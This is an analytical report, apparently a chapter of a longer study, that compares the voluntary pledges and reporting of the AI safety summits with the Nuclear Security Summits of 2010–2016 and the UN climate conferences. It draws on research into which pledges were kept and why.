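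| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Paris, February 2025 | Panel appointed; dialogue due in July 2026 | Set up by the UN, not the summits | Too early to judge |
| Trusted AI Commons and related projects | New Delhi, February 2026 | Named in the declaration | Voluntary; governments only "took note" | No government has a duty that outsiders could check |

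## What did the Nuclear Security Summits achieve with invitations and voluntary pledges?

The AI summits have no regular check on whether promises are kept, but the Nuclear Security Summits had one. Between 2010 and 2016, about 50 governments met every two years to discuss keeping nuclear material from terrorists. As at the AI summits, they came by invitation and made voluntary pledges. From the second summit on, most of them reported in writing on what they had done. The summits sped up some valuable work, especially the removal of bomb material from countries that no longer needed it, but did much less about the largest stockpiles.

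### How the summits worked

A terrorist group would need highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium to build a nuclear bomb. Producing either takes a large industrial plant, so the group would almost certainly have to steal the material or buy it from a thief. More than 50 countries once had some of this material, partly because research reactors at universities and civilian institutes ran on HEU.

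*Improving Nuclear Security* (2021) recounts that President Barack Obama promised in April 2009 to lead an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He hosted the first summit in Washington a year later, with 47 countries. Later summits took place in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, with 52 or 53 countries each time.

*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) is the fullest record of the pledges. The report was written for the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, and a partner organisation. In an essay in the report, Laura Holgate, the American sherpa, explains that almost 200 leaders would have been too many for a productive meeting. The organisers chose a mixed group, hoping that other countries would accept its agreements as more legitimate than those of a like-minded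 club. Israel attended alongside Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and India alongside Pakistan. Iran, North Korea, Syria and Belarus took no part.

Between summits, senior officials from dozens of countries, known as sherpas, met in private. These meetings let them float ideas and work through disagreements, according to *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, a Harvard study by Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016). The sherpas negotiated a communiqué for the leaders to issue, much like an AI summit declaration. Every participant had to agree to it, so it was general and contained caveats.

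A country could also announce a pledge of its own, which participants called a house gift. In 2010, for example, Ukraine pledged to give up all its highly enriched uranium. House gifts needed no other country's consent, and Bunn and colleagues thought many were more meaningful than the communiqués.

From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, called gift baskets. Governments could stay out of a basket but could not block it. In 2014, 35 countries promised to meet the aims of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) voluntary security guidance and to let foreign experts periodically review their arrangements. China and India joined the pledge at the last summit, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Era for Nuclear Security*. Jamil and Goyette, in *Gift Baskets for South Asia*, think that climate negotiators later copied the model successfully.

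At the next summit, countries reported on their progress. Ukraine had removed its highly enriched uranium by March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. Every participant published at least one progress report, and nearly all published one for each summit they attended. Amandeep Gill, who was India's sherpa and later wrote a history of the summits, thought having to bring something to the next meeting made governments learn faster. *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process* (Sethi, 2020) reviews that history and quotes him describing the original idea as using "international peer pressure" to force the pace.

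The hosts also used the leaders' time differently from the AI summits' hosts. In The Hague, the leaders had to respond to the simulated loss of a radioactive device, an exercise that Sethi lists among the series' most notable innovations.

### What the summits achieved

Several organisations have counted the results, but they counted different things. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, also publishes an index that scores countries on factors such as their security rules and treaty membership. NTI (2023) counts a country as holding weapons-usable material only if it has at least one kilogram.

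| What the source counted | Total | How it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges (Kutchesfahani and colleagues) | More than 935 by 53 countries | Countries' own progress reports and leaders' statements, 2010–2016 |
| Countries that gave up their HEU (Kutchesfahani and colleagues) | 14 | December 2010 to August 2017; five of the 14 took no part in the summits |
| Countries that gave up all weapons-usable material (Bunn and colleagues) | 17 | From the start of Obama's presidency to March 2016; includes plutonium and ignores small research samples |
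| Countries that still had such material (Bunn and colleagues) | 27 | March 2016; includes three countries with just under a kilogram |
| Ratifications of the amended nuclear protection treaty (Bunn and colleagues) | 93 | Mid-March 2016; 24 of these came before the four-year effort |

The 935 pledges vary greatly in importance and include both Argentina's disposal of its HEU stock and Algeria's new master's degree course in nuclear security. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the report's own summary, which lists more than 100 national commitments at each of three summits and more than 70 at the other. These minimums add up to less than half of 935. The larger total probably includes work that countries reported without having pledged it first.

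The total also doesn't show how many pledges countries kept. Kutchesfahani and colleagues used verb tenses to separate finished work from work in progress, so a reader has to go through 53 country profiles to count the kept pledges. The profiles list the gift baskets that each country joined, but not whether it carried them out.

The evidence on bomb material is much better. The lists of 14 and 17 countries share ten names, and most of the difference comes from the dates and from including plutonium. By Bunn and colleagues' figures, the pace increased, from 13 countries giving up their material between 1991 and 2008 to 17 in roughly the next seven years.

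The summits don't deserve all the credit for this. The United States had been converting research reactors to safer fuel since 1978, and it helped with nearly all the removals. The summits therefore boosted a programme that already had staff, money and a method. Their dates do seem to have mattered in some cases. Mexico finished in the same month as Ukraine, and the United States removed material from Belgium and Italy shortly before the summit in The Hague.

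Kutchesfahani and colleagues also credit the summits with three HEU-free regions: South America, Southeast Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe. Their definition of Central and Eastern Europe must exclude Belarus, which Bunn and colleagues list among the countries with weapons-usable material.

#### The treaty that missed two deadlines

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mainly with civilian material in international transport. In 2005 its members agreed to an amendment that extended it to storage and use inside countries, and to sabotage. The amendment could take effect only after two thirds of the treaty's members, about 100 countries, ratified it.

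The 2012 summit called for the amendment to take effect by 2014. The 2014 summit pledged to work for it to take effect later that year, but governments missed that date too. The United States, which had started the series, ratified the amendment only in 2015, after Congress had spent seven years arguing over the necessary legislation, including its provisions on the death penalty and wiretapping.

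In mid-March 2016 the amendment still needed nine more ratifications. On 1 April, at the last summit, Obama announced that enough countries had ratified it. This third attempt to use a summit as a deadline seems to have worked, perhaps because governments knew there would not be another summit.

Kutchesfahani and colleagues describe a five-fold increase in ratifications between 2009 and 2016, although Bunn and colleagues' figures suggest it was slightly more than four-fold. By 2018, 47 of the 53 summit countries had joined, compared with about half of all other countries. Taking part in the summits may explain part of that gap, but the organisers had also invited many of the countries with nuclear industries, which had more reason to join anyway.

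#### The four-year goal

The summits fell short of Obama's goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material, as Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* (2016) noted. But Bunn and colleagues found that governments had dealt with one especially dangerous category. In countries without nuclear weapons, every site with enough high-quality highly enriched uranium for the simplest type of bomb had either been cleared of it or received significant security improvements by the end of 2013.

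### What the summits left out

The summits concentrated on civilian nuclear material, although most of the world's nuclear material is under military control (83%, according to a 2016 opinion article in The Japan Times). Washington also kept disarmament and the spread of nuclear weapons out of the discussions. Sethi thinks this narrow focus ensured the series' success, and it is hard to see how Israeli and Arab leaders could otherwise have negotiated at the same table. But 15 participants, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, issued a joint statement in The Hague calling for a broader approach. Bunn and colleagues cite it as an example of resentment at the exclusion of disarmament.

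Inviting only some countries also had drawbacks. In January 2016, six countries with weapons-usable material, including Iran, North Korea, Syria and Belarus, had yet to join the treaty amendment. These four may well have refused whatever the format, but peer pressure could not work on countries that were not there. Holgate also lists resentment about the summits' exclusivity among the reasons hopes for the series remained unfulfilled.

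Russia was the most important absentee. It has the world's largest stocks of nuclear material, spread across some 200 buildings. It took part in the first three summits but refused to attend the 2016 summit in Washington, as its relations with the United States deteriorated over Ukraine. By then most of the two countries' nuclear security cooperation had stopped, which probably mattered more than Russia's absence from the summit.

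Each government decided what to include in its progress report, because governments had rejected a proposal for a common reporting form before the 2012 summit. A country could describe a new training centre and leave out an unguarded reactor. Kutchesfahani and colleagues relied mainly on these reports and sent their drafts to the countries' embassies to confirm details, so their work is a good record of what governments said they had done.

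Outside inspection could give a different picture. American teams assessed 43 foreign sites with nuclear material subject to US controls between 2009 and early 2015. Eleven did not meet IAEA guidelines on the first visit, and six of those held stocks in the largest category.

Governments may not know about their own weaknesses, so even an honest progress report can be wrong. In 2012, peace protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, got into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores HEU. Bunn and colleagues write that a week earlier, American officials would have named Y-12 as one of their most secure sites.

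### What happened after the last summit

The leaders tried to pass their work on to existing institutions by approving action plans for five of them, including the IAEA, the United Nations and Interpol. Forty countries also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group to follow up on the pledges, according to *Some reflections on nuclear security diplomacy*.

Experts were sceptical from the start. Matthew Bunn wrote that the final communiqué contained "no firm new nuclear security commitments" and that the plans added little to what the institutions were already doing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*. *After NSS glamour, sustainability questions linger* (Pomper, 2016) contrasted the motorcades and group photographs with the weak framework the leaders left behind.

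The IAEA's next ministerial meeting, in December 2016, gave the sceptics some support. The United States wanted ministers to bring pledges, as leaders had done at the summits, but few did. Holgate writes that the countries most active at the summits went back to familiar arguments about funding, military material and disarmament, and that the IAEA's larger membership was not the main problem. Two years after the last summit, she thought lower-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

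NTI's index shows a longer decline. Neakrase reported from the 2020 edition that improvement had slowed sharply since 2018, and thought this was partly because the summits had ended. NTI (2023) found security getting worse for the first time. *Revitalize Nuclear Security Confidence Building*, part of that edition, reports that Brazil was the only country with nuclear facilities to have joined the amended convention since 2020.

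The latest edition, from NTI (2026), found that nuclear security had deteriorated dramatically in both Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material. Russia has suspended cooperation and is producing more material. The US score fell more than any country's ever had between editions, mainly because the US nuclear regulator has lost much of its independence. NTI also identifies 12 countries that are still improving their own security and helping others.

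The end of the summits is only one possible cause of this decline. Bunn and colleagues reported slower progress in March 2016, before the last summit met. The United States had helped remove more than 300 kilograms of material a year from 2009 to 2013, but only 135 kilograms in 2014 and 141 in 2015. Governments had finished many of the easier jobs, and American spending on the international programmes had fallen from over $800 million in 2012 to just over $500 million. The two summits held in this period did not reverse the trend.

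The United States and Russia had led the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, one of the five bodies that received an action plan in 2016. Its work paused after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to NTI (2026), its American-backed successor does not include Russia, China or India.

The index has limits as evidence. It scores laws, treaties and policies, which can lag behind what happens at a reactor. This may be why it recorded improvement until 2018, while Bunn and colleagues saw a slowdown from 2014. NTI's staff are also likely to think that the summits mattered, because NTI supported them through a parallel dialogue with industry and experts, and by 2018 Holgate was leading its nuclear materials programmes. But the large drop in the American score, which NTI attributes to changes at the regulator, has little to do with whether leaders meet every two years.

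### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Both the nuclear and AI summits had selective guest lists, sherpas, general joint texts and voluntary pledges. The nuclear summits still have a better record on their most important promises, mostly because of other factors.

#### Verification

Outsiders can easily check whether a country has given up its highly enriched uranium, because a shipment leaves a known building, usually with another government's help. Bunn and colleagues point out that the result also lasts, because a site without the material no longer needs guarding. A few promises from the AI summits were as easy to check, such as the promise of a scientific report. But a company's promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to check, because the company runs the tests and chose the threshold itself.

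Most nuclear pledges were not so easy to check either. Outsiders can hardly tell whether guards are alert or managers take the threat seriously. Countries keep the details of their defences secret, as AI companies do, and Bunn and colleagues wrote that no government or agency had a complete picture of nuclear security around the world. The strongest results came where governments had pledged something physical and countable, so the choice of pledges explains part of the difference between the nuclear and AI summits.

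#### Who holds the dangerous thing

Governments own or license the places where nuclear material is kept, so a president who pledged to empty a research reactor could usually do so. The most capable AI models, by contrast, belong to companies, mostly American and Chinese. Most governments at an AI summit control no such model and can only promise to study the problem or pass laws at home.

The Seoul hosts sensibly responded to this by asking the companies for pledges directly. But a company that breaks its pledge does not have to face the governments at the next summit, and it may not even be invited.

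#### Commercial stakes

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) in ageing research reactors was often more of a burden than a benefit, and the United States was willing to help remove it. Governments were much less willing to give up material they had a use for. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), countries that extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel have kept adding to their stocks. In 2016, an attempt to have the HEU-free regions formally recognised failed because some countries wanted to keep the option of using HEU to power naval vessels.

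A leading AI model is its developer's main product, and a delay of a few months can cause the developer to lose customers to a rival. Its value to its owner makes it more like the plutonium than the disused reactor fuel, so the removals are a poor guide to what an AI company will give up voluntarily.

#### Great-power interest

The American and Russian governments both feared nuclear terrorism between 2010 and 2015, which Sethi thinks contributed to the summits' success. Neither country gained anything from a badly guarded reactor in a third country. After they fell out over Ukraine, the summit format was not enough to keep Russia taking part.

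The United States and China have no comparable agreement about AI. Each sees a lead in the technology as a strategic advantage, and Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, described "deep fractures in international AI governance". Even at their most cooperative, the nuclear powers kept their own military stocks largely off the agenda, and the Paris statement on AI similarly covered only civil uses.

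#### Reporting to the same group

The nuclear summits brought together nearly the same governments four times to discuss the same narrow subject, and about 50 of them submitted written reports at each of the last three. The AI summits have changed their guest list and theme almost every time. The Seoul hosts asked some participants to report on their Bletchley promises, but no later host made this routine, and the companies that had promised safety frameworks did not present them in Paris.

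This is the only one of the five differences that a host could largely remove by itself. Switzerland can ask everyone it invites to Geneva to bring a report, but it cannot end the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Even the nuclear hosts could not persuade governments to fill in a common form, however, and governments mostly stopped bringing pledges once ministers attended instead of leaders.

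## What happened to the pledges made at climate summits?

Unlike the nuclear and AI summits, climate diplomacy has a founding treaty that almost every government has joined. The treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, has a permanent secretariat and requires members to report. But governments and companies also use the yearly climate conferences to announce voluntary pledges outside the treaty, much as they do at AI summits. Many of these pledges are old enough to judge, and researchers have checked several hundred of them, with mostly disappointing results.

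### How a climate conference reaches agreement

The treaty's members meet each year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP. They have never agreed on a rule for voting, so they decide by consensus, which lets a few determined governments block a text. The secretariat accredits observers, such as campaign groups, business associations and universities, who can follow the open sessions but usually not the final bargaining.

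Because nearly 200 governments can't draft a text together, the full climate conference passes subjects to contact groups, which pass the hardest sentences to smaller drafting groups. Ministers or leaders settle the last disputes in private rooms. Every government then has to accept the result, including those that weren't in the room. AI summit hosts don't need every government to accept the text, because a government that dislikes it can leave its name off.

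### Copenhagen, 2009

Two days before the Copenhagen conference was due to end, delegates were still asking which documents they were negotiating from, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 17 December 2009* (2009). Most of the world's leaders were on their way. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister and president of the conference, gathered about 30 governments in a side meeting, where they wrote a short text called the Copenhagen Accord.

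President Obama then announced a deal to the press, without mentioning the other 29 countries in the room, according to Dialogue Earth's *The last minute deal*. The full conference had not yet seen the text. Rasmussen presented it at about three in the morning and proposed a one-hour break to read it, according to a Harvard Kennedy School case study.

Venezuela, Bolivia and Cuba were among the countries that refused to adopt the accord. *Copenhagen and After* (2013), from South Centre, a research body run by developing countries, calls the side meeting a "hijack attempt" and reports that governments objected first to the process and second to the content. But the meeting included Ethiopia, India and China, so it was not only for rich countries. The Maldives, Grenada and Lesotho, which have a great deal to lose from climate change, wanted the conference to adopt the accord.

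According to the Third World Network, Britain and Slovenia proposed either voting on the text or adopting it with the dissenters' names in a footnote. Other governments replied that the rules allowed neither. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) records that, after hours of argument, the conference decided only that it "takes note" of the accord, and set up a procedure for countries to join later.

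The accord still had some effect. More than 100 governments joined it, and the next conference, in Cancún, adopted most of its content in formal decisions. In the accord, rich countries had promised to raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, and by the OECD's count they reached that sum in 2022. The small meeting produced a usable text, but Rasmussen gave the other governments too little time to consider it and no part in writing it.

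### Paris, 2015

Six years later, France had leaders come to its conference only for the opening day. About 150 gave speeches and went home, so they could give their negotiators political backing without drafting anything themselves. Governments had also agreed to write their own climate plans and submit them in advance, so negotiators didn't have to settle who should cut how much, a question that had done a lot of damage in Copenhagen.

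Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, presided. Like Rasmussen, he relied on small meetings, including "indabas", a southern African format in which senior delegates look for common ground. But he took each new draft back to a committee open to every government and promised that there was no secret text.

Even so, the organisers partly stage-managed the ending. American officials objected to a "shall" that would have made rich countries' emissions targets a legal duty. The secretariat changed it to "should" in a list of technical corrections that it read aloud, and Fabius brought down his gavel before Nicaragua's delegate could object.

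The 2015 Paris climate summit probably succeeded mainly for reasons other than how it was staged. The United States and China had announced their climate targets together a year earlier, which no host could have arranged. According to *Effective and geographically balanced?* (Chan, Falkner and colleagues, 2016), a summit that the UN secretary-general held in 2014 also helped by building momentum and a more hopeful story about climate action. Governments could also agree more easily because each had chosen its own target, but together their plans were far too weak to keep warming below 2°C.

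The Paris Agreement resembles the Seoul company pledges in that governments set their own targets, as companies set their own thresholds. But governments are legally required to submit a plan every five years and report on progress, and the conference periodically reviews their combined efforts.

DDP's *A Decade of National Climate Action* (2025), based on work by national experts covering 21 countries, concludes that the Paris Agreement has had a real impact on climate action. But the world is still on course to warm by 2.6–3.1°C this century, according to a UN estimate cited in *Ten Years of Paris Agreement* (Manimaran, Prasad and Sharma, 2025).

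Governments have also met the reporting duty less reliably than a treaty obligation might suggest. The third round of plans was due on 10 February 2025, the same day as the Seoul companies' deadline. Seven months later, only 30 countries had submitted one, while 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework without any legal duty to do so. Many more governments submitted plans shortly before that November's conference, so the meeting seems to have worked better as a deadline than the official date.

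### Two Glasgow pledges

Britain hosted the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, two years before it hosted the AI summit at Bletchley. Alongside the formal negotiation, it promoted pledges by groups of willing governments, companies and investors, as hosts often do. Of the 203 voluntary initiatives that Manimaran and colleagues studied, Britain led 33, more than any other country. The three countries that led the next most had also hosted a conference.

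#### Methane

Governments in the Global Methane Pledge promised to cut the world's methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that stays in the air for a fairly short time, so cutting it slows warming quickly. *Getting back on track to reduce methane emissions* (2026), from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, reports that 159 countries and the European Commission have joined the pledge.

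Emissions are still rising. The institute's researchers and UN colleagues added up the plans that governments have submitted and found that carrying out all of them would cut emissions by at most 11%. A cut twice as large, 22%, would be possible at relatively low cost. Reaching 30% would require nearly all the cuts that existing technology makes possible.

The 30% target is shared, so no government is responsible for a specific part of it. Any signatory can correctly say that it could not have met the target alone. This weakness is common in summit pledges, and the Seoul commitments avoided it by asking each company for its own document.

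The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses satellites to find large methane leaks and alerts the governments concerned. It has sent more than 5,000 alerts, but only ten countries respond to at least 80% of theirs, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). UNEP wants the overall response rate to reach 80% by 2030.

Ministers discussed methane again in November 2026, at the COP31 conference in Antalya, Türkiye. Juan Pablo Escudero, who attended for a methane project at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought methane was one of the few subjects with a real chance of agreement (Escudero, 2026, *The Methane Emergency Is Not a False Alarm*). Late in the talks, the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, was still urging governments to keep methane in the conference's final decision.

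#### Forests

More than 140 countries promised to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030 when they signed the Glasgow leaders' declaration on forests. Tropical forest loss is about 70% higher than it should be by now to meet that goal, according to Mongabay's *Tropical forest loss falls in 2025 but world still off track* (2026).

The latest data are more encouraging than those on methane, though a good deal depends on which forests one counts:

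- The tropics lost 4.3 million hectares of primary (old, largely undisturbed) forest in 2025. That was 36% less than in 2024, according to the World Resources Institute's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Drops 36% in 2025, but Fires Threaten Global Progress* (2026), but Mongabay notes that it was still 46% more than a decade earlier.
- Deforestation of all kinds came to more than 7 million hectares worldwide, as Shah (2026), in *World Lost More Than 7 Million Hectares of Forest in 2025*, reported. It fell by 15%, the sharpest drop for several years. But governments have built up a shortfall of 10.7 million hectares against the 2030 goal since 2021, according to Nitnaware (2026), in *Global deforestation falls 15 per cent, but world remains off track*.

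One year of lower forest loss does not establish a trend, and tropical loss reached a record in 2024, partly because of fires. The declaration probably deserves little of the credit for the improvement. The World Resources Institute attributes the improvement largely to Brazil and considers strong policies and enforcement important. Brazil signed the declaration in 2021 under President Jair Bolsonaro, but clearing in the Amazon stayed high until Lula replaced him in 2023 and strengthened enforcement.

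The treaty does not require anyone to report on the Glasgow forest declaration. Instead, researchers and campaign groups check progress regularly in the Forest Declaration Assessment, published every year since 2015. The assessments began six years before Glasgow because governments and companies had made a similar promise in New York in 2014. Chan, Falkner and colleagues warned in 2016 that declarations like the New York one would achieve little without follow-up. In 2026 Brazil led work on another plan, a "deforestation roadmap", but some countries did not sign on, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

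### How many voluntary initiatives produce anything?

The pledges on methane and forests are well known and have good data. Most voluntary initiatives are less well known and lack such data, so researchers usually ask the simpler question of whether an initiative has done anything that matches its purpose.

The 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development, in Johannesburg, made this kind of promise popular and led to about 340 registered partnerships between governments, companies and other groups. *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2015) reports that more than five years later, about 38% had little or no measurable output. Another 86 were active, but in ways unrelated to their stated goals. Together, these two groups made up 211 partnerships, or about 62%. Only 30% of the partnerships seemed to have staff, and 15% had a budget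 plan.

Chan, Falkner and colleagues applied the same method to 52 initiatives from the UN's 2014 climate summit. They assigned each initiative up to three main functions and looked for matching outputs. An initiative that promised to train people, for example, should have held training sessions or published materials. After about a year, 29% of the initiatives had outputs matching all their functions and 36% had outputs matching some.

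That is a better record than Johannesburg's, but the comparison makes the newer initiatives look slightly better than they were. Some of the best performers were already running before the summit, and others belonged to an established body, the International Renewable Energy Agency, so they didn't need to hire anyone. Of the 14 initiatives that set out to raise or distribute money, only four had done so. The test is also lenient, because a workshop counts as output even if emissions don't fall.

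Organisers do not seem to have learned much from one summit to the next. *Assessing the effectiveness of orchestrated climate action from five years of summits* (Chan, Hale and colleagues, 2022) examined 276 initiatives and found that those from more recent summits performed no better than earlier ones. NewClimate (2022), a German research institute, found that productivity was falling.

The newest evidence conflicts on whether climate initiatives are becoming more effective. *Ten Years of Global Climate Action* (Chan, Glass and colleagues, 2025) concludes from 387 initiatives that effectiveness is improving. Radboud University's *2025: the year that proved climate action is falling short*, which describes an analysis of 387 initiatives by two of the same researchers, reports that effectiveness has stagnated in recent years. Both could be true if most of the improvement came early in the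 decade.

Manimaran and colleagues, at an Indian think tank, sorted 203 initiatives from 2015 to 2024 by what outsiders could find out about them. They included only initiatives in which national governments played a key part, so their study is the closest match to the AI summits' projects.

| Status | Share of initiatives |
|---|---|
| Met the stated goal | 5% |
| Regular updates, goal not yet met | 39% |
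| Occasional updates, little evidence of progress | 32% |
| Nothing since the launch announcement | 6% |
| Stalled, or no status that outsiders can verify | 17% |

Many of these initiatives are young and have goals for 2030 or later, so the 5% is less damning than it looks. The 23% in the last two rows are harder to excuse, since posting an update takes almost no effort.

Over half of the 203 initiatives had no clearly defined target, and only 28% had a budget. Over 70% of those with regular updates had organisational and monitoring arrangements, while only 14% of the stalled ones had monitoring. Only about ten initiatives met their goals, and about eight of those had started with clear targets.

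These figures don't prove that a target or a budget makes an initiative work, because people who are serious about an initiative are more likely to set a date and hire staff. But Chan, Hale and colleagues found that summits which emphasised minimum requirements for how initiatives are organised could improve results. A host can therefore help by turning away projects that have no target, budget or staff.

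### Who gets into the talks

More than 92,000 people registered for COP31, according to *COP31 fosil yakıt şirketleriyle dolu!* (2026), an article on the Turkish activist site Enternasyonal Dayanışma. The article also cites an analysis that found one in 25 participants at the previous year's conference in Brazil had links to fossil fuels.

The campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out checked the provisional list of participants at COP31 against a database that scores companies' lobbying on climate policy. In *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) it identified 103 companies and industry groups with poor records, including ExxonMobil with 13 delegates and the International Emissions Trading Association with 29. About 500 people came for these groups, by four routes:

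- 222 had "party overflow" badges, which governments can give to people outside their negotiating teams.
- 203 came through non-governmental organisations.
- 45 were guests of Türkiye, the host.
- 31 belonged to countries' official negotiating delegations.

The coalition wants to keep such companies out, and some of its comparisons are striking but not very informative. It points out that these delegates outnumbered those of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines by 100 to one, but that country sent only about five people, mostly because a small state can't afford to send many. The 500 were about half a percent of everyone registered. That share can't be compared with the one in 25 from Brazil, because the new count leaves out fossil-fuel delegates whose employers don't have an especially bad lobbying record.

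None of these counts measures influence, and research on voluntary initiatives provides only indirect evidence of it. Business organisations made up 11% of participants in the 2014 initiatives and led 13% of the initiatives, while international organisations led half. Pattberg and Widerberg likewise found that international organisations and state agencies led most of the Johannesburg partnerships, so "privatization" describes them poorly. But they also cite research finding that some partnerships helped controversial technologies, such as nuclear energy and biofuels, gain UN recognition.

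Headcounts are especially misleading in the formal negotiations because decisions there require consensus. An oil company needs only one friendly government to block a sentence, so the 31 people on national delegations may matter more than the other 470. A company with good access to its own energy minister may not need to send anyone.

Disclosure has had some effect. Since 2023, delegates have had to state who they work for when they register. In 2025 the secretariat also asked observers who was paying for their attendance, but it exempted people attending on government badges, the route that most concerns campaigners. *EU governments at COP31* (Sabido, 2026), written for the campaign Fossil Free Politics, found that EU governments had brought hundreds of fossil-fuel lobbyists to the three conferences from 2023 to 2025. The governments brought fewer to COP31 in Antalya after public pressure,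 although France and Belgium continued the practice, according to *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026).

Kick Big Polluters Out was able to publish its analysis on the fifth day of the conference because it had the provisional list of participants. The participant list for the Bletchley summit named organisations but not people.

### Summits as theatre

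The political scientist Carl Death thinks that judging summits by their agreements misses much of what they do. In *Summit theatre* (2011), he studied the Johannesburg and Copenhagen summits, which are commonly regarded as failures. He argues that a summit is also a performance, with stages, scripts, casts and audiences. It presents certain leaders as legitimate and certain behaviour as responsible, and people around the world follow its example. Death sees this as a way of governing "at a distance" rather than a distraction from the real work.

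*Performing sustainable development* describes the Johannesburg summit as a mega-event that set out to show sustainable development to the world. The summit's partnerships fit that description well, because an organisation could present itself as part of the solution on the day it registered, whatever it did afterwards.

The host cannot fully control what happens at a summit. The Venezuelan delegate Claudia Salerno became one of the best-remembered figures of the Copenhagen conference by protesting against how Rasmussen had run it. J. D. Vance did something similar at the Paris AI summit.

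Death's argument explains why hosts care so much about photographs and opening sessions, but it is hard to test. If a summit changes companies' ideas of responsible conduct, the change should appear in what they do at home, but new laws, customers and rivals also influence them there. The spread of safety frameworks after Seoul could equally be explained by Death's theory or by companies simply meeting a deadline.

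### What carries over to the AI summits

AI summits could also use reporting duties, but the climate record is a reason to expect less of them. Many governments missed a treaty deadline for their national climate plans, so a Swiss request for voluntary reports would presumably do no better. The forest assessment is a more promising model because it needs no treaty or host, only a group of researchers who publish every year, even when the summits turn to other subjects. The AI summits have no equivalent yet, although several organisations have each assessed part of the record once or twice.

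The AI summits have already adopted scientific assessment from the climate process. Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which is slow and lets each of them weaken the wording, but also makes the findings hard for them to disown in negotiations. The International AI Safety Report needs no such approval, so it can appear every year, but no government has to accept its findings. Speed probably matters more than government approval because AI is changing so fast. Governments have been arguing since 2024 about when the next climate reports should appear.

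Near-universal membership is the feature of climate agreements that AI summits could least easily copy, and perhaps the one they need least. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so a climate agreement needs nearly all of them. Only a handful of countries have companies that build frontier AI, so limits that those few accepted would cover most of the danger. The others still have a strong claim to a say in how countries share the benefits and who bears the harms. The UN's new dialogue on AI suits that purpose better than a summit whose host picks the guests, because it is open to all UN members.

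The greatest advantage climate pledges have over AI pledges is that their targets can be measured. Anyone with satellite data can estimate methane leaks and cleared forest without asking the government that made the promise. AI safety has no agreed unit of risk. The nearest equivalent to satellite monitoring is outside testing of openly released models, such as the tests Britain's AI Security Institute has run on Chinese systems.

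A host could still ask for things that outsiders can count, such as the share of leading models that an independent body tested before release. Counting would not be enough, because a government can publicly miss a measurable target, as happened with methane. It can also reward the wrong thing, since companies could meet a testing target with hurried tests, just as an initiative from the 2014 summit could pass the researchers' check by holding a workshop.

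## Did the format itself make the difference?

Much of what the nuclear and climate summits achieved was due to conditions that no host controlled, and the same may be true of the AI summits. A host could affect the results by choosing how many governments to invite, fixing a date, arranging private access to leaders and putting the event on public display. But in the same three years the American government changed, each host pursued its own interests, AI companies raced one another, and some governments carried out policies they had already planned.

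Four summits cannot settle which of these causes mattered. The biggest obstacle is that the summits' size and American politics changed together.

| | United States under Biden | United States under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Small, invited summit | Bletchley, Seoul | None |
| Large summit | None | Paris, New Delhi |

Only a small summit under Trump or a large one under Biden could separate the effect of the format from that of the US administration. The nearest substitute for a small summit under Trump is the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), France invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI to a working lunch with the leaders, so the guests were much like those at Bletchley's closed session. The leaders called for a safer digital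 space for children, and otherwise discussed AI mainly in terms of supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Their texts didn't mention the reporting system for the G7's own AI code of conduct, which officials had updated a month earlier.

Évian had a short guest list but produced no firm commitments on frontier AI, which suggests that a short guest list is not enough to secure them. The comparison is imperfect because AI was one subject among many there.

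The closest case to a large meeting under Biden is the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024. Member states agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, but set no limits on frontier models.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Seoul had the same invitation list and leaders' group as Bletchley, though turnout was lower, and the same British and American governments were in office.

At Bletchley, governments agreed on general aims, and the testing statement set no deadline for companies. But in Seoul, six and a half months later, 16 companies accepted a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, and ministers accepted one for proposals on risk thresholds.

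The guest list hardly changed, so it can't explain this improvement. The comparison also fits poorly with two of the other hypotheses. Seoul's leaders met by video, so they had less informal access to one another than at Bletchley, and they had a smaller audience. CSIS noted slightly lower news coverage too, but still found at least two substantive outcomes.

Seoul's main advantage was coming second, because its organisers could ask for a kind of document that a few companies had already written. The two summits are therefore not independent trials of the same format. Comparing them suggests that meeting again within a few months helped, but it can't show how much of the progress would have happened anyway as more companies copied those first few.

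### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris and New Delhi summits were both large, and the same American administration attended both. It refused to sign the Paris declaration but endorsed the New Delhi one. Neither the number of guests nor the change of government in January 2025 can explain that difference.

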